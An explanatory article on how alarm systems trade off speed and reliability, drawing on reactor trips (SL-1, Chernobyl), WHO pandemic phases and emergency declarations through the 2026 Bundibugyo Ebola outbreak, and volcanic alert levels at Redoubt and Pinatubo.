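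Laratta (2015), in *Fixed Setpoints Introduce Error in Licensing Probability*, suggests that variable setpoints could avoid spurious low-power trips in CANDU plants, including those from the rate trip. He also proposes lowering the level setpoint by the amount the reading rises in one second, which is roughly the delay between the trip signal and the shutdown. If the setpoint is 120 and the reading is climbing by 10 a second, the trip acts at 110. This works when the reactor period, the time power takes to grow by a factor of e, is about ten seconds. With a period of ten milliseconds, a reading of 100 would be climbing at 10,000 a second, so the trip would act at once, but the power would still grow for about a second before the shutdown.

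### Limiting reactivity and using the heat

Designers guard against these fast surges by limiting how much reactivity anything in the plant can add, and how quickly. They give each control rod a limited effect and use drives that can only withdraw it slowly. Under the NRC's *Standard Review Plan*, the manual the regulator's staff use to assess designs, the accidents that remain possible must not significantly damage the coolant boundary or impair cooling of the core.

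Designers also choose a core that loses reactivity as it heats up, which is called *negative feedback*. As uranium-238 heats up, it absorbs neutrons over a wider range of energies, leaving fewer to continue the chain reaction. This Doppler effect begins as soon as the fuel warms and needs no sensor or moving part. Criterion 11 of the NRC's *10 CFR 50 Appendix A* requires that, in the power operating range, the net effect of such prompt feedback "tends to compensate for a rapid increase in reactivity".

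Feedback limits a surge, but the amount of reactivity added still determines how hot the fuel becomes. Suppose the reactor loses 0.00003 of reactivity for each degree Celsius the fuel warms, and a fault suddenly takes it 0.003 above prompt critical. The power stops rising once the fuel has warmed by 100 degrees. In the simplest model, the fuel warms by another 100 degrees as the pulse dies away, for a total of 200. If the fault had taken the reactor ten times as far above prompt critical, the total would be 2,000 degrees, enough to melt fuel that was already hot.

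With suitable fuel, feedback is reliable enough that operators can make a reactor prompt critical on purpose. The IAEA cites TRIGA research reactors, whose specially designed fuel allows them to produce pulses this way.

### SL-1: one rod could add too much

SL-1 was a small US Army prototype reactor in Idaho, meant to lead to power plants for remote sites. On the night of 3 January 1961, three men were preparing it for restart after the Christmas break. One of them had to lift the central control rod by hand to reconnect it to its drive. The rods had been sticking in recent weeks. According to Idaho National Laboratory, lifting the rod three inches was safe.

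The rod came up much further. Atomic Insights' *What Caused the SL-1 Accident?*, which its editor describes as conjecture supported by interviews and written records, says that raising this rod alone to 20 inches would make the reactor prompt critical. Atomic Insights' *Accident Consequences* describes a pulse of about four milliseconds that peaked at nearly 20 gigawatts, more than 6,000 times the reactor's rated power. All three men died. Investigators built a mock-up and had men of different strengths lift the rod. Idaho National Laboratory's *The SL-1 Reactor* reports that they concluded in 1962 that withdrawal by hand could explain the accident and that no other means of withdrawal fitted the evidence.

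A falling rod hardly moves in four milliseconds. Even an instantaneous trip would have had nothing to insert, because all the other rods were already fully in. The reactor was shut down until the lift began, so there was no earlier rise in power to serve as a warning.

SL-1 had negative feedback, but the rod had added so much reactivity that the feedback came too late to save the core. Atomic Insights attributes the end of the pulse partly to steam, which displaced water that the chain reaction needed. General Electric's *Additional Analysis of the SL-1 Excursion* (1962) treats the bursting of fuel plates as a shutdown mechanism alongside expansion and steam. Designers need to make the chain reaction stop before the fuel bursts.

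After the accident, the Atomic Energy Commission surveyed the country's 47 licensed reactors, and Idaho National Laboratory replaced two-page procedures with thick books. What is Nuclear's *The SL-1 disaster* draws the lessons that drives should limit how fast a rod can move and that withdrawing a single rod should never be enough to start a chain reaction.

### Chernobyl: heat and shutdown both added reactivity

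The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 was an RBMK, a design in which graphite slows the neutrons and the cooling water absorbs some of them. When water turned to steam, more neutrons were left to cause fission. A rise in power could therefore make more steam, which raised the power again. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a revision of the agency's first account, reports that losing all the coolant could increase reactivity by four to five times β with fuel in its normal mix of ages. The design documents had stated that losing the coolant would reduce reactivity.

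The emergency rods took 18 seconds to go in fully, and at first they could increase the reactor's power. Each rod had a length of graphite below it, with water beneath the graphite. As a fully raised rod started down, the graphite pushed that water out of the bottom of the core, which added reactivity there. Engineers had found the fault at another plant in 1983. The chief designer told the RBMK plants about it and promised changes, but never made them.

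The safeguard was a rule that operators keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core, a margin that was more important than they knew. According to a Soviet commission whose report the IAEA published alongside its own, if the core held the equivalent of only seven rods, the emergency shutdown system would add reactivity for its first eight seconds. Falling below the 15-rod limit triggered no alarm or automatic shutdown. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce each result.

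That night the operators ran a test at about 200 megawatts of heat, well below the planned power, with almost all the rods withdrawn. They pressed the shutdown button at 1:23:40. The World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* lists the signals for the rate of power rise three seconds later, when the power had passed 530 megawatts and was still climbing. The rods jammed about halfway down. The Soviet commission concluded that in such conditions the power could rise so fast that, by the time it reached the setpoints for level and rate of rise, substantial fuel damage was unavoidable.

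Experts still disagree about what started the surge. The IAEA thinks that steam from slowing coolant pumps probably contributed, and that inserting the control rods was probably decisive. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, disputed the IAEA's account of the pumps in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The danger from the steam is less in doubt. According to the European Nuclear Society's *neutron kinetics*, the share of steam in the coolant channels rose from a few percent to about 50 percent, and each extra percentage point added about 0.0003 of reactivity. That comes to about 0.014, or twice the delayed neutron fraction of fresh fuel. The Doppler effect was too weak to stop the surge.

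The 1986 Soviet account blamed the operators, partly for blocking a trip that would have shut the reactor down when the turbine stopped. The first IAEA report said this trip would have saved the reactor. The 1992 revision withdrew that claim, because the trip would have inserted the same rods into the same core and might only have destroyed it slightly sooner. The revision still criticised the operators for changing the test on the spot and for leaving the rods where they could not act quickly.

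In the remaining RBMKs, engineers added fixed absorbers and more highly enriched fuel to weaken the steam effect, and replaced the faulty rods. They also installed 24 fast rods designed to remove more than twice β of reactivity in less than 2.5 seconds. The IAEA says that amount was a cautious estimate of what a complete loss of coolant could add after the changes. The fast rods alone would not have been enough in the old core, where the same loss could add more than twice as much reactivity as they were designed to remove. Alarms and trips can protect a reactor while its period is long compared with their response time. For shorter periods, designers have to prevent the reactor from reaching them, or ensure that the heat ends the surge before the fuel fails.

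## WHO pandemic phases and emergency declarations

Epidemics develop more slowly than reactor surges, but responding to them also takes longer. Laboratories may need weeks to identify a new virus, and in 2009 the first doses of a new influenza vaccine took about five months to arrive. The World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, has therefore tried since 1999 to define in advance which observations should trigger an alarm.

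WHO has used two alert systems. *Pandemic phases* track how far a new influenza virus has progressed towards worldwide spread. A *public health emergency of international concern*, or PHEIC, is a formal alarm that WHO's Director-General can raise over any disease, or over a chemical or radiological hazard. Its legal basis is the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among nearly all countries. The 2005 version came into force in 2007.

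### The phases of 1999 and 2005

WHO published its first pandemic influenza plan in 1999, two years after doctors in Hong Kong found the first human cases of H5N1, a bird influenza virus. The plan divided the period before a pandemic into levels within a "phase 0", from the first human case of a new strain to confirmed spread between people. Phase 1 was the start of the pandemic. WHO would declare it once the virus had caused several outbreaks in one country and spread to others, with a pattern of illness indicating that serious disease and death were likely in at least part of the population.

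In 2005 WHO switched to six numbered phases and dropped the condition about serious disease. Phase 3 meant that a new virus had infected people but had rarely, if ever, spread between them. Phase 4 meant small clusters with limited, highly localised spread from person to person. Phase 5 meant larger clusters, and phase 6 meant sustained spread in the general population.

H5N1 soon made phase 4 hard to apply. The virus killed about 60 percent of people with confirmed infections but seldom passed between people. In May 2006, eight members of an extended family in the Karo district of North Sumatra, Indonesia, fell ill, and seven died. Investigators concluded that relatives had probably infected one another. On a plain reading, this small cluster with limited, localised spread met the criterion for phase 4. However, the virus did not spread beyond the family, and WHO stayed at phase 3. The 2005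 plan let WHO staff weigh other evidence, and they saw no sign that the virus was adapting to people.

The wording was based on whether a virus had spread between people, but the danger depended on whether it could keep spreading. If each case infects 0.5 others on average, a chain of infection that starts with one person averages two cases in total and then dies out. If each case infects 1.5 others, roughly the figure for the 1957 pandemic, one case leads to about 58 new cases in the tenth round of infection. A virus that spreads at the lower rate can cause many small clusters without bringing a pandemic any closer.

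### The six phases of 2009

WHO spent 17 months revising the plan and received more than 600 public comments on a draft. The new phases appear in WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), the report of an outside committee that reviewed the handling of the 2009 pandemic. Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, chaired the committee.

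| Phase | Criterion | Main action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No animal influenza virus in circulation is known to have infected people | Countries write and rehearse pandemic plans |
| 2 | An animal influenza virus has infected people | As in phase 1 |
| 3 | A virus has caused scattered cases or small clusters, without enough spread between people to sustain community outbreaks | As in phase 1 |
| 4 | Verified spread between people that can sustain community outbreaks | The affected country attempts rapid containment; others get ready to respond |
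| 5 | Sustained community outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region | Affected countries carry out their national pandemic plans; others prepare for an imminent response |
| 6 | The same, plus sustained community outbreaks in at least one country in another WHO region | As in phase 5 |

Phase 3 now included small clusters, so an outbreak like the one in Karo no longer came near the threshold for phase 4. But the six phases led to only three sets of actions. WHO's review committee called the structure needlessly complex and suggested three phases instead: baseline, alert and pandemic.

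The action at phase 4 was *rapid containment*, an attempt to stop a pandemic at its source. The idea dated from late 2005. The 2003 response to SARS, a new coronavirus disease, had shown that an international operation could change the course of an epidemic, and two modelling studies suggested that the same might be possible with influenza. Health workers would isolate the sick, quarantine their contacts, restrict travel in and out of the area and give antiviral drugs to both infected and uninfected people. WHO held a donated stockpile of three million courses of the antiviral oseltamivir. The operation had to begin within three weeks.

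The danger point for this operation was when the virus had spread too widely to stop. Phase 4 left little time before that point, because WHO could declare it only after investigators had verified that the virus could sustain outbreaks in whole communities, and verification would use up part of the three weeks. Starting the operation at phase 3 would have gained time, but every H5N1 cluster would then have triggered an emergency operation against a virus that was going to die out anyway.

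### H1N1 in 2009

Mexican health officials noticed small outbreaks of influenza-like illness in February and early March 2009 but took them for the end of the ordinary influenza season. By 6 April, 444 of the roughly 2,600 people in La Gloria, a pig-farming community in the state of Veracruz, had fallen ill. Staff at WHO's regional office for the Americas saw local press reports and asked Mexico about them. On 12 April Mexico replied that the outbreak might constitute a PHEIC.

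Meanwhile, two children in southern California had caught an influenza virus that the first tests could not identify. On 23 April, laboratories in Canada and the United States found that the Californian and Mexican viruses were genetically identical, a new H1N1 virus of pig origin. WHO's review committee traces how quickly WHO responded.

| Date | WHO's decision | Known spread |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April | PHEIC declared; phase stays at 3 | Mexico and the United States |
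| 27 April | Phase 4 | Also Canada, Spain and the United Kingdom |
| 29 April | Phase 5 | 148 confirmed cases in nine countries |
| 11 June | Phase 6 | 26,563 confirmed cases in 73 countries, as of 9 June |

WHO declared phase 4 and ruled out containment on the same night. Keiji Fukuda, a senior WHO official, told journalists that the virus had already spread too widely. It had been circulating for at least six weeks when laboratories identified it, and the modellers had allowed only three weeks to start containment, so faster decisions in Geneva could not have saved the plan. WHO instead sent its oseltamivir to Mexico and 71 low-income countries to treat patients.

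WHO took another six weeks to declare phase 6, which required sustained spread within communities. By 18 May, Japan had 129 confirmed cases, Spain 103 and the United Kingdom 102, but infected travellers could account for some of these. WHO waited until it had unmistakable evidence of such spread in more than one region. It ended both phase 6 and the PHEIC on 10 August 2010.

### Spread without severity

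None of the criteria for phases 4 to 6 concerned how ill the virus made people, so a new influenza virus that caused nothing worse than a sore throat could have reached phase 6. Two days before the phase 6 declaration, Fukuda explained that a higher phase would mean wider spread, not more serious illness. When Margaret Chan, the Director-General, declared phase 6, she said she expected the pandemic to be of moderate severity, at least in its early days.

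Phase 6 accurately described where the virus was and, if anything, came late. But it also set off actions that planners had designed with a much deadlier virus in mind, after spending much of the previous decade thinking about H5N1. In phases 5 and 6, WHO called on affected countries to carry out their national pandemic plans, which about three quarters of the world's countries had. Some vaccine manufacturers also had advance-purchase agreements with governments that took effect when WHO declared phase 6. These contracts worked rather like a reactor trip, except that they were triggered by the virus's geographic spread.

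Waiting to learn how severe the disease was would have delayed vaccination. Vaccine makers grew the virus in chicken eggs, and the new strain grew poorly in them. Governments therefore had to order doses months before they would arrive, and WHO's review committee found that severity remained very uncertain until well after those orders had to be placed. Early figures from Mexico were alarming. Of 899 patients admitted to hospital by 1 June, 58 became critically ill, and 41 percent of those 58 died. Many of the severely ill were young. In August a panel of advisers to the US president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. The midpoint of that range was about five times the death toll later estimated.

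Counts of hospital patients are a poor guide to the severity of an epidemic because they leave out everyone who recovers at home, as most people with H1N1 did. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths worldwide by August 2010, but the true number was higher because many people died untested. Dawood and colleagues later estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* that between about 150,000 and 575,000 people died in the first year. WHO estimated at the time that seasonal influenza killed 250,000 to 500,000 people a year. Most people who die of seasonal influenza are old, whereas 87 percent of the pandemic's deaths in the United States were among people under 65.

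By the time vaccine was plentiful, public interest had faded in some countries. Planners had expected people to need two doses, but one turned out to be enough for most. Some governments were left with unused batches, while many poorer populations had little or no vaccine throughout the pandemic.

### The dispute over the definition

A page on WHO's website had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". In May 2009 WHO removed such wording without announcing or explaining the change. Critics, including politicians at the Council of Europe, suspected that WHO had lowered its standard so that it could declare a pandemic. Some alleged that it had done so to enrich vaccine makers.

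Peter Doshi, an American researcher who studied influenza policy, argued in *The elusive definition of pandemic influenza* (2011) that WHO had not changed its definition of pandemic influenza, because it had never formally adopted one. It had published many descriptions, some of which mentioned severity, but it declared the 2009 pandemic under its criteria for phases. Doshi thought the missing definition showed that planners assumed a new virus would bring disaster. Planners who assumed this had no reason to measure severity. In an earlier article in the medical journal *BMJ*, he had proposed that officials match their response to how widespread and how severe a disease was, so that a widespread but mild infection would not trigger the measures meant for a widespread and deadly one.

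WHO replied that it had not changed its definition and that a pandemic depended on spread, not severity. This is right about the 2005 and 2009 phases but fits less well with the 1999 plan, under which WHO would declare a pandemic only if serious illness and death were likely. However, WHO dropped that condition four years before H1N1 emerged, so it cannot have done so to suit the new virus. Chan also rejected the charge of commercial influence, writing to *BMJ* in June 2010 that such interests had never played a part in her decisions.

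WHO's review committee agreed with critics on several points. It faulted WHO for lacking a consistent measure of severity and for changing its web pages without explanation, which invited suspicion. WHO had also kept secret the names of the Emergency Committee, the outside experts who advise the Director-General on a PHEIC. When WHO published the names at the end of the pandemic, it disclosed that five members and an adviser had declared potential conflicts of interest, none of which it had judged serious enough to exclude anyone. The reviewers also objected that Chan had consulted only three of the Emergency Committee's officers before deciding on phase 5.

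But the reviewers found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced, or tried to influence, WHO's decisions, and they noted that no critic had produced any direct evidence. They had interviewed staff, advisers and industry representatives, and WHO had given them unrestricted access to its internal documents. However, Chan had proposed the review herself, and WHO staff provided its secretariat and briefing papers. The timing of phase 6 is probably stronger evidence, because an organisation trying to trigger contracts for vaccine makers would have had little reason to delay the declaration while cases multiplied in Europe and Japan.

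### Risk-based phases after 2013

The reviewers recommended that WHO simplify the phases and measure the severity of every influenza epidemic, including seasonal ones, so that its staff would have practice before the next pandemic. They suggested indicators such as hospital admissions, deaths, the groups most at risk and the strain on health services.

WHO's interim guidance of June 2013 reduced the phases to four: *interpandemic*, *alert*, *pandemic* and *transition*. These describe the worldwide situation as a continuum, and no set number of affected countries or regions triggers a move from one phase to the next. WHO also separated national action from the global phase, advising each country to assess its own risk, taking into account how easily the virus spreads, how ill it makes people and how well local hospitals are coping.

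A country with no cases, or only mild ones, no longer has to start its full pandemic plan because of outbreaks on two other continents. But each government must now decide for itself during the emergency, whereas the old phases had settled much of that decision in advance. WHO's phases apply only to influenza, so they were of no direct use when a new coronavirus appeared.

### Notification and the all-or-nothing alarm

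A PHEIC depends on somebody telling WHO about an outbreak. Under the 2005 Regulations, each country has a *national focal point*, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. Countries must report four diseases in every case, within 24 hours of assessing the event:

- smallpox;
- polio caused by wild poliovirus;
- human influenza caused by a new subtype;
- SARS.

One confirmed case of any of these four diseases is enough to require notifying WHO, because they are so rare or unusual that a single case is abnormal. The same threshold would produce constant false alarms for most diseases. For everything else, officials ask whether the event has a serious effect on public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could well spread across borders, and whether it is likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, they must notify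 WHO. Mexico used this procedure when it reported the outbreak in La Gloria, 13 days before the PHEIC.

The duty to notify works only if a country can detect the disease. WHO's review committee reported on a questionnaire answered by 128 of the 194 countries bound by the Regulations. As few as 10 percent of those that replied had fully established the required capacities for surveillance and response. In some countries the focal point lacked the authority to pass information to WHO in time.

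The International Health Regulations define a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) as an extraordinary event that poses a risk to other countries through international spread and may need a coordinated international response. They set no numerical threshold, and the Director-General decides whether an event qualifies, normally after consulting an Emergency Committee. The declaration allows WHO to issue *temporary recommendations*, such as advice on screening travellers, but countries face no penalty for ignoring them. During the 2009 H1N1 outbreak, WHO advised against restricting trade, but several countries still banned pork from Mexico, the United States and Canada, even though eating pork did not spread the virus.

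Until 2025 the Regulations had only one alert level, the PHEIC. This made the decision to declare one awkward, because a declaration could lead to trade and travel bans against a country that had reported honestly. During an Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, the Emergency Committee declined three times to recommend a PHEIC, partly out of concern about such bans. WHO declared one in July 2019, after more than 2,500 cases.

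### COVID-19

WHO learned of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, China, on 31 December 2019. The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 but could not agree on whether the outbreak was a PHEIC. Several members thought it was too early, given that the only options were to declare one or not, and the committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, who had succeeded Chan as Director-General, declared a PHEIC on 30 January.

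WHO counted 581 confirmed cases worldwide on 23 January and 7,818 a week later, more than 13 times as many. Part of the increase came from wider testing, so infections were probably growing more slowly than confirmed cases. An independent panel led by former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency by 22 January.

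The panel was more critical of what happened after the declaration. Most governments waited to see how the disease would develop, and the panel called February 2020 a lost month. A PHEIC was then the highest alarm in international law, according to allAfrica's *Six Years After Covid-19's Global Alarm*, but many governments did not act forcefully until March. On 11 March Tedros described COVID-19 as a pandemic. The word had no legal effect under the Regulations, yet it drew more attention than the formal alarm had six weeks earlier. An earlier PHEIC would have gained eight days, while the wait for action after the actual declaration lasted about a month.

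### The pandemic emergency level

Countries agreed in 2024 to add a higher level, the *pandemic emergency*, and the amended Regulations came into force in September 2025. The United States had rejected the amendments that July. A pandemic emergency is a PHEIC caused by an infectious disease that meets four further conditions:

- it has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so;
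- it is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it requires rapid, fair and closer international coordination that involves whole governments and societies.

The condition about health systems takes account of the disease's consequences, which the 2009 phases left out. An infection that spread everywhere but caused only mild illness would be unlikely to qualify. The words "high risk" also let the Director-General act on a forecast, whereas phase 6 required outbreaks that had already happened. But all four conditions require judgement, and none has a numerical threshold. Two well-informed experts could disagree in the third week of an outbreak about whether hospitals in several countries were at high risk of being overwhelmed.

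The first major test came in May 2026, with an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Uganda. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the better-known Zaire type, with no approved vaccine or treatment. Tedros declared a PHEIC on 17 May, two days after the outbreak became official. By then, according to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the Congolese province of Ituri had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Two travellers from the DRC had also tested positive in Kampala, the Ugandan capital. Eight of the first 13 samples had been positive, which suggested that the known cases were a small part of the total.

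Tedros had consulted the health ministers of both countries but had not yet convened an Emergency Committee. WHO (2026) said in a briefing three days later that no Director-General had previously declared a PHEIC before convening one. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him that the epidemic was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency. WHO rated the risk as high in the region but low globally.

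Skipping the meeting saved two days, but the virus had probably been spreading for a couple of months. Its early symptoms resemble those of malaria and typhoid, which are common in Ituri, and routine Ebola tests, designed for the Zaire type, did not detect it. Samples had to travel 1,700 kilometres to Kinshasa, which had the only laboratory in the country that could identify the virus (Anderson, 2026, *WHO: Ebola Outbreak Is a Deadly Regional Threat But Not a Global Pandemic Risk*). Fighting had also displaced more than 100,000 people, including health workers.

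By 17 November there were 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Cases had also appeared in Kenya and Nigeria, though both had stopped finding new ones. WHO renewed the PHEIC on 18 November, but by late November 2026 it had still not declared a pandemic emergency over this or any other disease. The outbreak was by then the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record, but it remained mostly within one country, so it fitted the first of the four conditions poorly.

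WHO declared the PHEIC at a much lower official case count than in West Africa in 2014, when it waited until more than 1,700 cases had been reported. Yet Daily Sabah's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains international emergency* reports that infections and deaths rose about twice as fast as in the first six months of the West African epidemic. Armed groups and distrustful residents attacked health workers and their vehicles. Some staff, unpaid since August, went on strike. About two thirds of the confirmed deaths were outside treatment centres, so many patients had probably spent their most infectious days at home.

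Uganda received the same alarm on the same day. Its government postponed the Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can draw up to two million people. As of late August, Uganda had had no new cases since 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). It had started with far fewer infections and had no war in the affected area, so its success does not prove that the Congolese authorities could have done the same. They lacked the security, staff and vaccine to make use of the early declaration.

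## Volcanic alert levels and how often they rose in time

Congolese officials had an early alarm in May 2026 but lacked the means to act on it. People who live near a volcano, by contrast, can usually save themselves by leaving, but scientists often cannot tell them when to go or whether an eruption is coming.

A *volcanic alert level* is a number, colour or word that an observatory uses to report a volcano's state of unrest or eruption. Most scales have three to five steps. Green, 0 or 1 usually means that the volcano is quiet, and red, 4 or 5 that an eruption is close or under way, although a few countries number their levels the other way round. For a village on the slopes, the danger point is the start of an eruption big enough to reach it, because nobody can outrun a *pyroclastic flow*, a fast cloud of hot gas and rock. The level therefore has to rise during unrest, before such an eruption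 starts.

### Earthquakes, swelling ground and gas

Magma on its way up breaks rock, lifts the ground and gives off gas, and observatories look for all three signs.

Earthquakes are usually the main evidence. Seismometers around the volcano measure their number, strength and depth. The type of shaking also helps identify its cause, because breaking rock tends to produce sharp, high-frequency shaking, while moving gas and fluid produce slower vibrations and sometimes a continuous tremor. Locating the source takes more than one instrument. The Alaska Volcano Observatory counts a volcano as seismically monitored only if it has at least four working seismometers (Cameron, Prejean and colleagues, 2018, *Alaska Volcano Observatory Alert and Forecasting Timeliness*).

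GPS stations and tiltmeters measure ground swelling, and satellite radar can map it. Gas helps identify the cause of the unrest. Large amounts of sulphur dioxide point to magma, whereas a volcano that is only heating its groundwater should release little. Scientists can interpret all these readings better if they know what is normal for the volcano. Pallister, Papale and colleagues (2019), in *Volcano observatory best practices (VOBP) workshops*, therefore recommend at least minimal monitoring of every potentially hazardous volcano, including quiet ones.

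No volcanic reading has a safety limit like the one for coolant pressure in a reactor. Nobody knows how many earthquakes mean that a given volcano must erupt, and magma often stalls underground. The danger also doesn't always rise with the readings. Earthquakes can die away shortly before an eruption, either because the magma is so near the surface that it has no more rock to break, or because it has lost gas and stiffened for a while. An observatory that lowered its alert level as soon as the earthquakes stopped would sometimes lower it just before an eruption.

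### Choosing a level

In Alaska, observatory staff usually discuss the data and agree on a level, and the scientist in charge has final responsibility. When an eruption is imminent or under way, the staff on duty can issue warnings themselves, which saves time.

Japan relies more on written criteria. The Japan Meteorological Agency publishes which observations correspond to each level at each volcano, and its monitoring officials apply these criteria. Takagi and Yamasato's *Volcanic warnings based on appropriate evaluations of volcanic activities* describes how the agency chooses the thresholds. Suppose a volcano has had three small eruptions, with earthquakes peaking at 60, 70 and 30 a day just before them. The agency would set the criterion for level 2 at 30 earthquakes a day, so that a repeat of the activity before any of the three would trigger a warning. If the volcano had also once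 had 40 earthquakes in a day without erupting, the agency would still keep the criterion at 30 and accept the risk of a false alarm.

About half of the Japanese volcanoes with alert levels have no observed eruption on which to base criteria. For some of these, the agency borrows criteria from a similar volcano. For others, it uses the most abnormal reading on record, so if a volcano's busiest day had 100 earthquakes, the criterion for level 2 is 100 or more earthquakes in a day. That number has no known relation to an eruption.

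Schemes also differ in the information they give the public. Winson, Costa and colleagues (2014) compared those of 11 countries. The fullest ones list the phenomena, such as earthquakes or gas, that justify each level, summarize the volcano's state in a line, give a time scale in days or weeks, and recommend an action. Others leave some of these out. For example, the colour code that Alaska has used since 2007 has no time scale, and New Zealand's levels describe only the present state of the volcano. In Japan, at level 3, authorities close the area near the volcano and tell residents to watch for changes and, depending on the situation, to prepare to evacuate elderly people and others who need help. Current schemes in the Philippines include criteria, an interpretation, recommendations and the conditions for lowering the level, according to PHIVOLCS, the country's institute of volcanology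 and seismology.

Attaching an action to a level saves time in a crisis, but a volcanologist who raises the level may then in effect be ordering an evacuation. Paolo Papale, an Italian volcanologist, argues that this makes scientists responsible for decisions outside their expertise, and that a scale with a few fixed steps can make them seem better at prediction than they are. Yet most of the observatories at the workshops that Pallister and colleagues summarise issue their own levels. They try to meet Papale's concerns by agreeing the procedure with civil protection officials before a crisis.

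### The Redoubt aircraft encounter

Volcanologists at Rabaul, in Papua New Guinea, had alert levels in the early 1980s, but most of today's schemes date from the years after the eruptions of Redoubt in Alaska and Pinatubo in the Philippines.

In December 1989 a Boeing 747 on its way to Anchorage flew into an ash cloud from Redoubt volcano and lost power in all four engines. The crew landed safely, but the aircraft suffered $80 million in damage. The Alaska Volcano Observatory had warned of the eruption about 18 hours before it began, but pilots and air traffic controllers also needed a quick way to learn what the volcano was doing and whether it was emitting ash.

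During the same eruption, the observatory introduced a colour code that focused on ash. Orange, for example, meant ash no higher than 25,000 feet. Russian volcanologists in Kamchatka adopted the Alaskan code in 1993. In 1997 the observatory added a time scale to yellow, which then included an eruption "possible in the next few weeks". It dropped the times and the ash heights in 2007, when it switched to an international aviation code.

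### Pinatubo in 1991

Pinatubo had not erupted for about 500 years, and many people nearby did not know it was a volcano. Nearly a million people lived around it, and thousands of indigenous Aetas on its slopes. In August 1990, after a large earthquake in the region, Aetas reported rumbling and cracks in the ground. A government team attributed a landslide there to aftershocks and rain and reassured residents. On 2 April 1991, steam explosions opened a line of new vents. Sister Emma Fondevilla, a nun who worked with the Aetas, reported the explosions to the Philippine institute, which had no instruments on the mountain.

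The institute set up a seismograph, which soon recorded hundreds of earthquakes, and on 7 April it advised everyone within 10 kilometres of the summit to leave. Scientists from the US Geological Survey joined them later that month. On 13 May the joint team measured the volcano's gas emissions from a helicopter and found about 500 tonnes of sulphur dioxide a day, which convinced them that magma was involved. Emissions rose tenfold in the next two weeks. On 19 May a colleague overseas who had seen only earthquake data faxed them that the swarm was "not very dangerous". They set his advice aside because they had the gas measurements.

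The scientists at Pinatubo could not promise a prediction, since nobody had monitored the volcano before and there was almost no record of what precedes an eruption of that size. Instead they introduced a five-level alert scale. *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings* (Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues) sets out the scale in full, and *People's Response to Eruption Warning* (Tayag, Insauriga and colleagues) gives the dates when the level and the evacuation radius changed.

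| Date in 1991 | Alert level | Stated meaning | Evacuation radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | No scale yet | | 10 km |
| 13 May | 2 | Magma probably rising; could eventually lead to an eruption | 10 km |
| 5 June | 3 | Eruption possible within two weeks if the trend continues | 10 km |
| 7 June | 4 | Eruption possible within 24 hours | 20 km |
| 9 June | 5 | Eruption in progress | 20 km |
| 14 June | 5 | Eruption in progress | 30 km |
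| 15 June, main eruption | 5 | Eruption in progress | 40 km |

The main eruption, one of the largest of the century, came ten days after the alert was raised to level 3 and eight days after it was raised to level 4. More than 60,000 people had fled before the worst of it. Punongbayan and colleagues estimate that more than 20,000 of them would certainly have died if they had stayed. The eruption killed between 200 and 300 people, most of them when roofs collapsed under ash that a typhoon had soaked, nearly doubling its weight.

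The lead time depended on where people lived. Those within 10 kilometres had more than two months, those between 10 and 20 kilometres had eight days, and those between 20 and 30 kilometres had one day. People further out received the advice on the day of the eruption. Some orders also arrived late. Tayag and colleagues surveyed 234 people from the danger zones, of whom 86 percent had received an evacuation order, and 30 percent of those received it two or more days after officials had issued it. Such a delay did little harm near the summit, where the first order went out in April, but it used up all the lead time in the outer zone.

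Of the 234, 58 percent left when and as advised, 11 percent left without waiting for an order, and 23 percent delayed. Another 6 percent sent only some family members away or let some return. Some had crops to harvest or no transport, and others thought the eruption would not reach them or that their god, Apo Namalyari, would protect them. Only five never left. The survey covered only survivors, but the dead were a very small share of the people at risk.

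The scientists used "possible within 2 weeks" to mean that they could no longer rule out an eruption in that time. The press and public misread this. They first thought the volcano would erupt exactly two weeks later and then, after an explanation, that it would erupt at some point within the two weeks. Level 4 ("within 24 hours") could be misread in the same way. The first large explosion came five days after Level 4 was declared, so anyone who took the wording as a promise had reason to stop believing the scientists by the second day.

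The scale also reached its top level too early. The scientists had meant level 5 for large explosive eruptions but left out those words to keep the scale simple. On 9 June observers thought they saw pyroclastic flows, and the level went to 5. This fit the scale's wording, because lava had reached the surface two days earlier and explosions had begun, though Live Science's *Pinatubo Flashback, June 9, 1991* calls it a false alarm. It left no higher level for the far larger eruption on 15 June, so the evacuation radius had to convey the growing danger instead.

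The same fault caused an overreaction in 1992. Lava began to ooze quietly into the crater in July, and the institute went from level 3 to level 5 but left the evacuation radius at 10 kilometres. Some local officials remembered what level 5 had meant the year before and ordered people out of villages up to 20 kilometres away. That December the institute reserved level 5 for large explosive eruptions and loosened the times to "days to weeks" at level 3 and "hours to days" at level 4. The version in Manila Bulletin's *fast facts mt pinatubo volcano alert signals* also recommends evacuations at the top two levels.

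The 1991 alert system included waiting periods in case activity lulled before an eruption. After activity declined, the scientists had to wait a week before lowering the level from 4 to 3, and 72 hours before lowering it from 3 to 2. These waits could keep an alert in place for longer than necessary, but they reduced the risk of sending people home too soon.

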